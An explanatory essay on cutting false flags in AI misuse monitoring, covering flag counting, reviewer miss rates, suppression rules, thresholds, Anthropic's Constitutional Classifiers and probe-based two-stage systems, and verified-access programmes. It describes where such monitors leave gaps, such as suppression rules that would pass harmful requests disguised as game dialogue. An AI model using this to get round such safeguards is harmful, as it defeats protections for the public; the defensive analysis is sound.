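An operator can also make rare misuse easier to see by narrowing the traffic before clustering it. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on only those. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system, but others led to further Clio runs, manual review and the removal of some accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit. If 150 of 10 million conversations involved such misuse, they would make up 0.0015% of all traffic but 0.75% of a selection of 20,000 that contained all 150. However, the operator has to know which topic to select.

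### What each remedy costs

No single way of counting always brings misuse to the top. The table shows one week of made-up counts for three groups of flags.

| Group | Flags | Accounts | Average flags in previous weeks | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murders in a game | 47,500 | 40,000 | 48,000 | −500 |
| One novelist's horror story | 400 | 1 | 390 | 10 |
| Phishing campaign | 150 | 5 | 0 | 150 |

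Ranking by number of flags puts the campaign last. Counting accounts as well shows that the 400 flags about the horror story come from one person, and moves the campaign above it. But counting only accounts would make a single dangerous user look trivial, and would treat a company whose thousands of employees share one account as a single user. An attacker can also open more accounts.

The operator could reduce the novelist's repeated flags to a few events by merging duplicates, for instance by combining all flags from the same account and rule within an hour. A longer window would merge more repeats, but it could also combine separate attempts at misuse. Repetition can also be evidence of misuse, since one failed login is normal but 10,000 are probably an attack. The operator should therefore record the number of original flags with each merged event.

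Merging helps most if the campaign's flags repeat less than the ordinary ones. If each ordinary event produced ten flags, merging would leave about 200 events a week, with a standard deviation of 14. If the campaign's 150 flags were all separate events, they would raise the weekly count more than ten standard deviations above the average. If the campaign also produced ten flags per event, it would add only 15 events, raising the count by 1.1 standard deviations, the same as before merging.

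A cap limits how much any one source can add to the total. With a cap of 20 flags per account, the novelist would contribute 20 instead of 400. The cap would hardly affect the game, whose flags are spread over 40,000 accounts, so the operator would need a second cap, on flags per application. The operator also needs the uncapped counts, because capped totals don't measure the reviewers' workload and would hide an account's jump from 30 flags a week to 3,000.

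Ranking by excess over the baseline puts the campaign first. It might also have ranked Julisch's suspected channel first, which he describes as starting at the end of the month. But any misuse already present when the operator measured the baseline gets counted as normal. If the operator keeps updating the baseline, a slowly growing campaign can also go unnoticed.

For groups with few flags, the normal distribution understates how often large jumps happen by chance. If a group averages two flags a week and then produces nine, the excess is almost five standard deviations. The chance of a jump at least this large is about 1 in 3 million under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 4,200 under a Poisson distribution. An operator watching 1,000 such groups would see one by chance about once a month on average.

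Stratified sampling reserves some reviews for small categories, which ensures that somebody looks at them. A random sample of 400 from 50,000 flags would have about a 30% chance of missing a category of 150 flags entirely. If the operator instead set aside 30 of the 400 reviews for each of ten small categories, only 100 would remain for everything else, and the margin of error on the largest category's estimated precision would be about twice as wide.

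Counting the flags that remain after removing those with known causes can reveal a small campaign, but only if the operator defines those causes accurately. If a definition is too narrow, some of the game's swings stay in the remaining count, and if it is too broad, it also removes any misuse that matches it. The latter is also the main danger of suppression rules.

### How reviewers respond to mostly false flags

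Better counting won't help if reviewers dismiss a correct flag. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2013, when attackers stole card data from customers of Target, an American retailer. A few months earlier, the company had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system. The system raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but we can't tell from one case whether earlier false alarms were responsible.

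In a survey before the interviews, 14 of 20 people who worked in security operations centres agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, while four did not. In the interviews, one analyst said he lost respect for alarms that had no clear explanation, but another participant said that analysts who work for outside customers raise too many alarms because they are afraid of missing one.

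The study did not measure how often analysts missed real attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research by Kokulu and colleagues, in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since some analysts don't call a harmless detection a false positive.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups of participants judging simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they detected.

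Participants' precision could have fallen without their judgement getting worse. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of true alarms and 30% of false ones. Their precision would be 73% in the first group and 30% in the second, a relative fall of 58%. The extra time participants took also doesn't suggest that they had begun to dismiss alarms without thinking. However, a short experiment can't reproduce months of dismissing the same flag, and 86% is well below the 98% in the example service.

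*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of this research, suggests that frequent false alarms may help analysts by teaching them what normal activity looks like. This view rests partly on personal experience. It is plausible when the false alarms vary, but reading the same one 1,000 times probably teaches an analyst very little.

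In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms from a security operations centre to 12 of its employees and asked whether each alarm indicated a true security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. They may have been recognising familiar alarms instead of working through the evidence, though the study can't establish that. If so, they might also dismiss an attack that looked like a familiar false alarm.

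### What searches for rare targets show

Much more evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. They distinguished sensitivity, or how well people can tell targets from other items, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people require before they report a target. With z as the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a given probability:

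sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A person who catches 84% of targets and wrongly reports 16% of other items has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If their criterion rises to 0.8 and their sensitivity stays at 2, they will catch only 58% of targets and wrongly report about 4% of other items.

Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "no target", by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), with no reliable change in sensitivity. People could still tell targets from non-targets but demanded more evidence before reporting a target. This is a reasonable way to reduce the total number of errors, but a poor one if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

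The true shift may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen if journals favour striking findings. Caruso and colleagues also identified about 140 suitable comparisons but could obtain data for fewer than half.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead conclude, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. They compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, shorter reviewing sessions might help more than telling reviewers to lower their criterion for flagging.

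In visual search experiments, feedback after every decision made the shift in criterion larger. If most flags are harmless, telling reviewers the correct verdict after each one may therefore do harm, because it keeps reminding them that "harmless" is usually right. But when people sorted items into categories without feedback in other experiments, they broadened a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who gets no feedback and rarely sees real misuse might likewise start to call borderline conversations harmful. Reviewing flags resembles sorting as much as visual search, so it is hard to predict which way reviewers will err without testing them.

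The operator can test reviewers by adding known harmful items to the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) similarly added trials with known targets to a search for a letter T among Ls, and told participants afterwards whether they had been right. This reduced the number of misses.

In their next experiment, participants looked for two rare letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often the added trials contained that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the added trials drew people's attention to the features of the more frequent letter but didn't make them inspect more items. If reviewing flagged conversations works the same way, adding known phishing messages would help reviewers notice phishing but would do little to help them notice weapons requests.

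This is a particular problem for the rarest misuse. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that when people looked for two targets at once, they missed the rarer one more often and took longer to find it. Reviewing small categories in their own sessions might reduce this effect, and the operator could then add known examples from the same category to those sessions.

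## Removing a cause without losing real detections

An operator who has confirmed a benign cause of false flags can usually stop them in several ways, some of which let through much more real misuse than others. Suppose tests confirm that the detective game's 3,000 false flags come from murders the model narrates and a crisis-line notice the system prompt requires.

| Fix | Applied to the game | Real misuse it could miss |
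|---|---|---|
| Change the source | Show the notice on the game's own screen instead of in the model's output | Almost none, because the classifier stays the same |
| Rewrite the policy | Allow fictional violence that gives no usable instructions | Anything the new wording allows by mistake |
| Add a suppression rule | Discard violence flags from this game | Requests for real help made inside the game |
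| Move the threshold | Require a higher score everywhere | Harmful conversations in any application that score between the old and new thresholds |
| Retrain | Add the game's harmless dialogue to the training examples | Misuse anywhere that resembles the new examples |
| Add a second stage | Have a slower model or a person check each flag | Whatever the second reviewer gets wrong |
| Verify users | Give wider access to accounts whose purpose the operator has checked | Misuse by a verified user or through a stolen account |

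An operator can compare fixes by counting the false flags removed for each real detection lost. In the example service, a higher threshold that cut the false positive rate tenfold and reduced recall from 90% to 60% would remove about 45,000 false flags and lose 300 detections, or 150 false flags per lost detection. A suppression rule that removes the game's 3,000 false flags does better if it loses fewer than 20 detections. The ratio treats all misuse as equally serious, so an operator should calculate it separately for weapons and for spam.

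### Changing the source, the rule or the policy

The company in Julisch's April log could have stopped about 108,000 alarms by changing the links that its search engine produced. The monitor would still have checked for encoded dots, so the company would have lost no detections. This is the safest kind of fix, but it's only available to someone who controls the source of the alarms.

Amazon is unlikely to remove "/exec/" from its web addresses to prevent one customer's false alarms. If the customer discarded every "/exec/" alarm, it would miss an attack on its own Cisco switches. Discarding only the alarms for traffic to Amazon would be much safer. The customer could also rewrite the rule to fire only when the destination is a switch with the flaw. This would stop the false alarms from other shopping sites too, but it requires an accurate list of switches, and any switch missing from the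 list would lose its protection.

Rewriting the policy is different because it changes which items count as harmful. If a new clause allows historical accounts of torture, the thumbscrew reply becomes harmless, and reported precision changes even if the classifier's behavior doesn't. Reviewers can label one audit sample under both versions of the policy, and someone responsible for the policy can then read every item that changed from harmful to harmless.

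When the classifier is a prompted language model, a clearer policy can also change its verdicts. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the prompts given to four models that searched computer logs for signs of attack. The second version defined most kinds of attack more precisely and named common harmless activity, such as temporary files created by the system. When GPT-5 mini looked for stolen data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.12 to 0.62. Gains like this came from fewer false positives, often with no change in recall.

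The new prompts did not always help. The researchers added no new definitions for the task of deciding whether an alert was real, and on that task Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 0.17 to 0.45 while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The researchers also refined the prompts by studying false positives in some of the scenarios they later tested, so gains on new logs are likely to be smaller.

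### What Julisch's filters discarded

Julisch was working with old logs and could not repair anything, so he tested suppression rules instead. He identified the causes of one month's alarms at a monitor, wrote rules to discard the alarms from those causes, and counted how many of the next month's alarms the rules would have discarded. Most of the rules were the generalised alarms themselves. Across 48 monthly logs from four monitors, the rules would have discarded an average of 70% of the alarms.

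| Monitor's location | Reduction in the next month's alarms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web-hosting site | About 95% on average | Outside machines kept contacting one web server after another |
| Internal network | About 95% on average | A network management system kept triggering the same alarms |
| Extranet (a network shared with outside partners) | 18% in February, 48% in September, 43% in October | A temporary fault in February, then a new worm called Nimda |
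| Outside a company's firewall | Nearly 0% in April and May, 90% in December | Mostly short-lived attacks, plus a temporary fault in April |

If two of the monitors averaged 95%, the other two must have averaged about 45%. A rule can only discard alarms from causes that existed when somebody wrote it. The March rules discarded almost none of the 1.4 million alarms from April's fault, and the April rules were of little use in May because the fault was gone.

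The 70% seems to be a simple average of monthly percentages, so a quiet month counts as much as that April. The share of all alarms that the rules would have discarded may have been well below 70%. But Julisch thought the figure was too low, because an operator could repeat the analysis as soon as the alarm count jumped, without waiting for the end of the month.

The 70% is a reduction in workload, not in false positives. Julisch wrote rules for attacks as well as benign causes, because an operator who understands an attack can respond in other ways, such as changing a firewall's settings, and no longer needs to read each alarm. Most alarms at the firewall monitor reported real attacks. Its best result, a 90% reduction in December, came from filtering out alarms about port scanning (probing machines to learn which services they run) that had begun in November. The rules were therefore mostly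 discarding correct detections that month.

Julisch also used the generalised alarms as rules for all sixteen monitors without investigating the alarms' causes, and the average reduction was again 70%. So the figure reflects how repetitive the alarms were, and it could be similar whether or not they were harmless.

### Writing safer suppression rules

Julisch claimed in his thesis that discarding alarms with benign causes is safe, but he did not measure the risk. He thought the risk depended on the rule writer's skill, whether attackers knew the rule, and how much the network changed, and he saw no clear way to quantify these factors.

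He also argued that the chance of losing a real alarm can only be judged against an alternative. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful flags when they have to read every flag, and would recognise 80% after a rule had removed most of the false ones. If the rule lost 1% of the harmful flags, reviewers would still catch about 79% of the original harmful flags, compared with 70% without the rule. But experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fewer false alarms make reviewers more accurate, so the operator would have to measure both recognition rates by adding known cases to the queue.

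Julisch's first advice was to write specific rules, ideally ones that check the raw traffic behind the alarm. A rule for the detective game could require the developer's account, the exact system prompt, the violence category and a flagged passage in the model's output. The account condition is necessary because anyone can copy a system prompt into their own application. Flags on what players type would still reach reviewers, who might then catch someone using the game to ask about a real murder.

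Specific rules become outdated sooner, however. By mid-October 2001, Nimda had spread so far that the September rules were too narrow to match most of its alarms. Widening a rule gives attackers more room to evade detection, so it's usually better to rewrite narrow rules often.

He also advised keeping the rules secret and deleting any that no longer discard many alarms. He suggested discarding only alarms about attacks that could not succeed, for instance because the target doesn't run the vulnerable software. This limits the damage from a wrong discard but doesn't make one less likely. An AI company could similarly suppress flags only in categories where a missed case would do little harm.

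### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold is quick to apply, but it affects every conversation on the service. In the editing experiment, the harmless game conversations scored an average of 0.82 against a threshold of 0.70. The operator would need a threshold well above 0.82 to clear most of them. Harmful conversations on any topic would then pass if they scored between 0.70 and the new threshold.

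The operator can estimate the loss before making the change by auditing only the flags in that range. If 10 of 200 sampled flags are on harmful content, the new threshold would lose about 50 real detections for every 1,000 flags it removed, or one for every 19 false flags. That ratio would be far worse than the 150 to one calculated above.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic set thresholds for classifiers that block help with chemical weapons. One classifier screened the user's input and another the model's output. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) while staying within limits on false positives. For example, the pair could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer chats from WildChat.

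A limit on the overall false positive rate can still leave one group of users badly affected. The finished system increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, but the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. An operator can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each group whose harmless work involves words that tend to trigger the classifier.

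### Retraining on harmless examples

An early version of these classifiers, which covered several kinds of weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With an improved method applied to the same written rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74% and fewer attacks succeeded.

The method starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples for each item, and other programs translate and paraphrase them. To reduce false positives, the researchers greatly expanded the permitted list. They also recalibrated the thresholds, varied the examples more and switched to a cheaper underlying model, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the expanded list contributed.

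The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on refusals. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved classifiers on a sample of prompts written to attack the early version. They acknowledge that nobody had specifically targeted the improved ones, and an attacker who did might have found different weaknesses.

An operator could use this approach by adding "combat statistics in games" to the permitted list. The classifier may then learn to treat anything laid out like combat statistics as harmless, including real harmful instructions. To prevent this, each harmless training example needs a harmful counterpart with the same topic and layout. The new examples should exclude harmless detections, such as an authorised tester's attack code.

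Retraining also changes the scores of items unrelated to the game, so the operator then has to recheck the thresholds and suppression rules for every category.

### Adding a second stage

A second reviewer, human or automated, can check the items that the first classifier flags and ignore the rest. The idea is old in intrusion detection. *Using Adaptive Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (Pietraszek, 2004) described a program that learned from an analyst's verdicts to tell true alarms from false ones, and could automatically discard alarms when it was confident that they were false. However, the analyst no longer corrects the program's mistakes on discarded alarms unless it keeps sending the analyst a random share of them.

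If an item needs a flag from both stages, the rates multiply:

combined recall = first-stage recall × share of harmful flags that the second stage confirms

combined false positive rate = first-stage false positive rate × share of false flags that the second stage confirms

Suppose the example service adds a grader to check its flags, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The grader would confirm 810 of the 900 true flags and about 2,500 of the 49,995 false ones. Precision would rise from 1.8% to about 24%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%. The grader would remove about 530 false flags for each true one it removed. If its specificity on flagged items were below 0.95, it would confirm more false flags.

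A second stage can't recover what the first one misses, but it lets the operator lower the first stage's threshold, because a first-stage flag no longer blocks anyone by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system averages the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe.

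The researchers ran the system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it refuse any queries. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the traffic the probe escalated.

They compared four designs. A high-risk attack here is one that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about dangerous weapons.

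| System | Live queries refused | High-risk attacks found | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 28 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 |

Letting one classifier read the input and output together reduced refusals the most, which suggests that missing context had caused some of the false positives. Adding a second stage hardly changed the refusal rate but greatly reduced the compute the system needed. The probe reduced compute further, though refusals rose slightly. The designs also differed in their underlying models, so these comparisons are approximate.

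The attack counts are too small to rank the last two designs. At the rate for two separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk attack almost half the time.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 0.38 points from 2025, which came from a different set of classifiers and a much smaller sample. The drop from the older design in the table is about a third. The summary also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Because that share includes an unknown number of correct refusals, it is roughly a ceiling on the false positive rate.

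In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured the possible downsides of a second check. They put a filter called Jev in front of a small language model and tested it on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter on the input | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter with some review of outputs | 5.6% | 4.0% |

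With the tiered filter, the model refused 17 fewer harmless prompts but answered 23 more harmful ones. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a much larger share than in the example service's traffic. At the service's base rate, the same percentages would mean about 680,000 fewer harmless refusals and 32 more harmful answers in 10 million conversations. The actual drop in refusals would be much smaller, because the harmless test prompts came from XSTest, a collection of prompts written to look dangerous. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned the tiers' thresholds together, the model answered fewer harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones.

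### Reasoning and voting in the second stage

Using a language model that reasons before giving a verdict as a second reviewer can lose real detections. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning improved accuracy overall but could reduce recall when the operator tolerated few false positives. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, as a safety classifier. With reasoning at its default threshold, it had 77% recall and flagged 15% of harmless items. At a threshold where it flagged only 1% of harmless items, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

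Reasoning pushed the model's scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the model initially gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% after reasoning. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmless items, so a 1% limit on false positives allows ten false flags. If reasoning gives 50 harmless items scores above 0.99, the threshold has to be higher than most of those scores, and it then excludes most of the harmful items too. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes had more moderate scores, so a threshold could separate more of them from correct verdicts.

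The 1% limit is relevant to a system like Anthropic's, whose second stage confirmed only about 1% of what it received. But the items that reach a second stage are harder than those in a general test, and a larger or newer model may behave differently. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept the strengths of each. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked badly, with zero recall at the 1% limit on several datasets.

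Another option is to require several models to agree. Anand and colleagues compared the false positives that five 2025 models produced on computer logs. In their more compact log format, 350 distinct false positives were each produced by only one or two models, and 19 by four or more. They suggest that combining models could reduce false positives, but didn't test this.

Voting would also lose real attacks that only one or two models detect. One part of the benchmark contained 19 cases of attackers moving from one machine to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash found seven of them, and the other four models found six, three, one and one, so a majority vote could have found at most five.

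Voting also can't remove an error if all the models react to the same words. In 18 of the 19 widely shared false positives, the models relied on alarming names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Four of the 19 were hard to label without knowing more about the organisation, so a vote against the official label may not have been wrong.

### Wider access for verified users

When the missing fact is the user's identity, the operator can check it once and record the result with the account. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals. Anyone can use the company's generally available models to review code or sort security alerts, but its classifiers may block work such as analysing malware or confirming that a security flaw is exploitable. Approved users are blocked less often. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

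The programme originally had one level of access, but Anthropic now offers three, starting with models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Organisations that use its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any level, while Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers can apply for the one called Defense Access. Having several levels lets an operator match the amount of checking to the danger of the work.

In an email to a user on 2 September, Anthropic (2026) explained that ransomware development stays blocked even for verified users. Approved users who are blocked on permitted work can send the details to the company for review. These reports help identify benign causes because they come from people whose purpose the company has already checked. They can't replace a random audit, since many users won't report a block.

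Verified users also no longer have to claim authorisation in their requests. In Campbell's study, such claims seemed to make refusals more likely. The remaining risk comes from dishonest members and stolen accounts. If thieves took over two of 5,000 verified accounts, the exemption would protect only those two, but they would be among the most useful accounts to steal.

The operator can limit that risk by still running the classifier on verified accounts and logging its flags instead of blocking requests. This only works if the operator keeps the data. In an earlier description of the programme, Anthropic required data retention and said that customers whose contracts ruled it out could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Some organisations with strict confidentiality rules may therefore have to put up with the false flags.

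### Testing a fix before relying on it

The operator should first run any fix silently, recording which flags it would remove while still sending every flag where it went before. A month is a sensible minimum if the cause might follow a monthly cycle. A silent run can't show how people will react to the change, though. Once the fix is live, attackers may notice that a certain kind of request no longer triggers a response and start to exploit this.

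During the silent run, the operator should try to get known harmful cases past the fix. Staff could write requests for real poisoning advice as dialogue for the detective game. A suppression rule discards every case that meets its conditions, so the percentage discarded depends on how the staff wrote the cases. It's more useful to find out how easily somebody could meet those conditions, and to add another condition if it's very easy.

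Reviewers should also read a random sample of the flags that the fix would discard. Suppose a rule would discard 40,000 flags, and reviewers examine 500 and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the discarded flags were harmful, the chance of finding none in 500 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, which is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

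The rule could be discarding up to about 240 real cases (0.6% of 40,000). Losing 240 of the example service's 900 true flags would reduce recall from 90% to 66%.

The clean sample is still good evidence that the rule does better than discarding flags at random. If the discarded flags were harmful as often as the service's flags overall, reviewers would expect about nine harmful ones in 500 and would find none in only about one of every 7,500 such samples. But this method can lower the limit only with a larger sample.

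| Flags sampled, none harmful | Upper limit on the harmful share | Real cases that could be among the 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 240 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 60 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 24 |

These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful item that was flagged. If a grader finds only 48% of harmful items, as GPT-5 did in Hu and colleagues' test, the limits would roughly double, so 240 would become about 500.

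Replaying old cases can give a tighter limit for less work. If the operator takes 300 confirmed true flags at random and the fix would discard none of them, the fix probably loses less than 1% of such cases, or at most nine of the example service's 900. This test only covers the kinds of misuse that reviewers have already recognised, so the operator also needs the sample of discarded flags, which can include misuse that nobody has confirmed before.

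The operator should set different pass marks for different categories. Losing up to 60 spam messages might be acceptable, but losing up to 60 requests for help with a weapon would not be. For a category like that, continuing to review every flag may take less work than proving that a rule is safe.

Once a fix is live, reviewers can keep sampling the flags it discards. If they check 500 a week and find no harmful ones in four weeks, the upper limit on real cases lost would fall from 240 to 60 a week, provided that traffic stays much the same.

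Every suppression rule should also have an expiry date, and should lapse early if the system prompt, the policy or the classifier changes. To renew a rule, the operator repeats the test and checks how many flags the rule still discards. The fault behind Julisch's April rules was gone by May, so keeping them would have saved almost no work, and they would still have discarded any attack that matched them.
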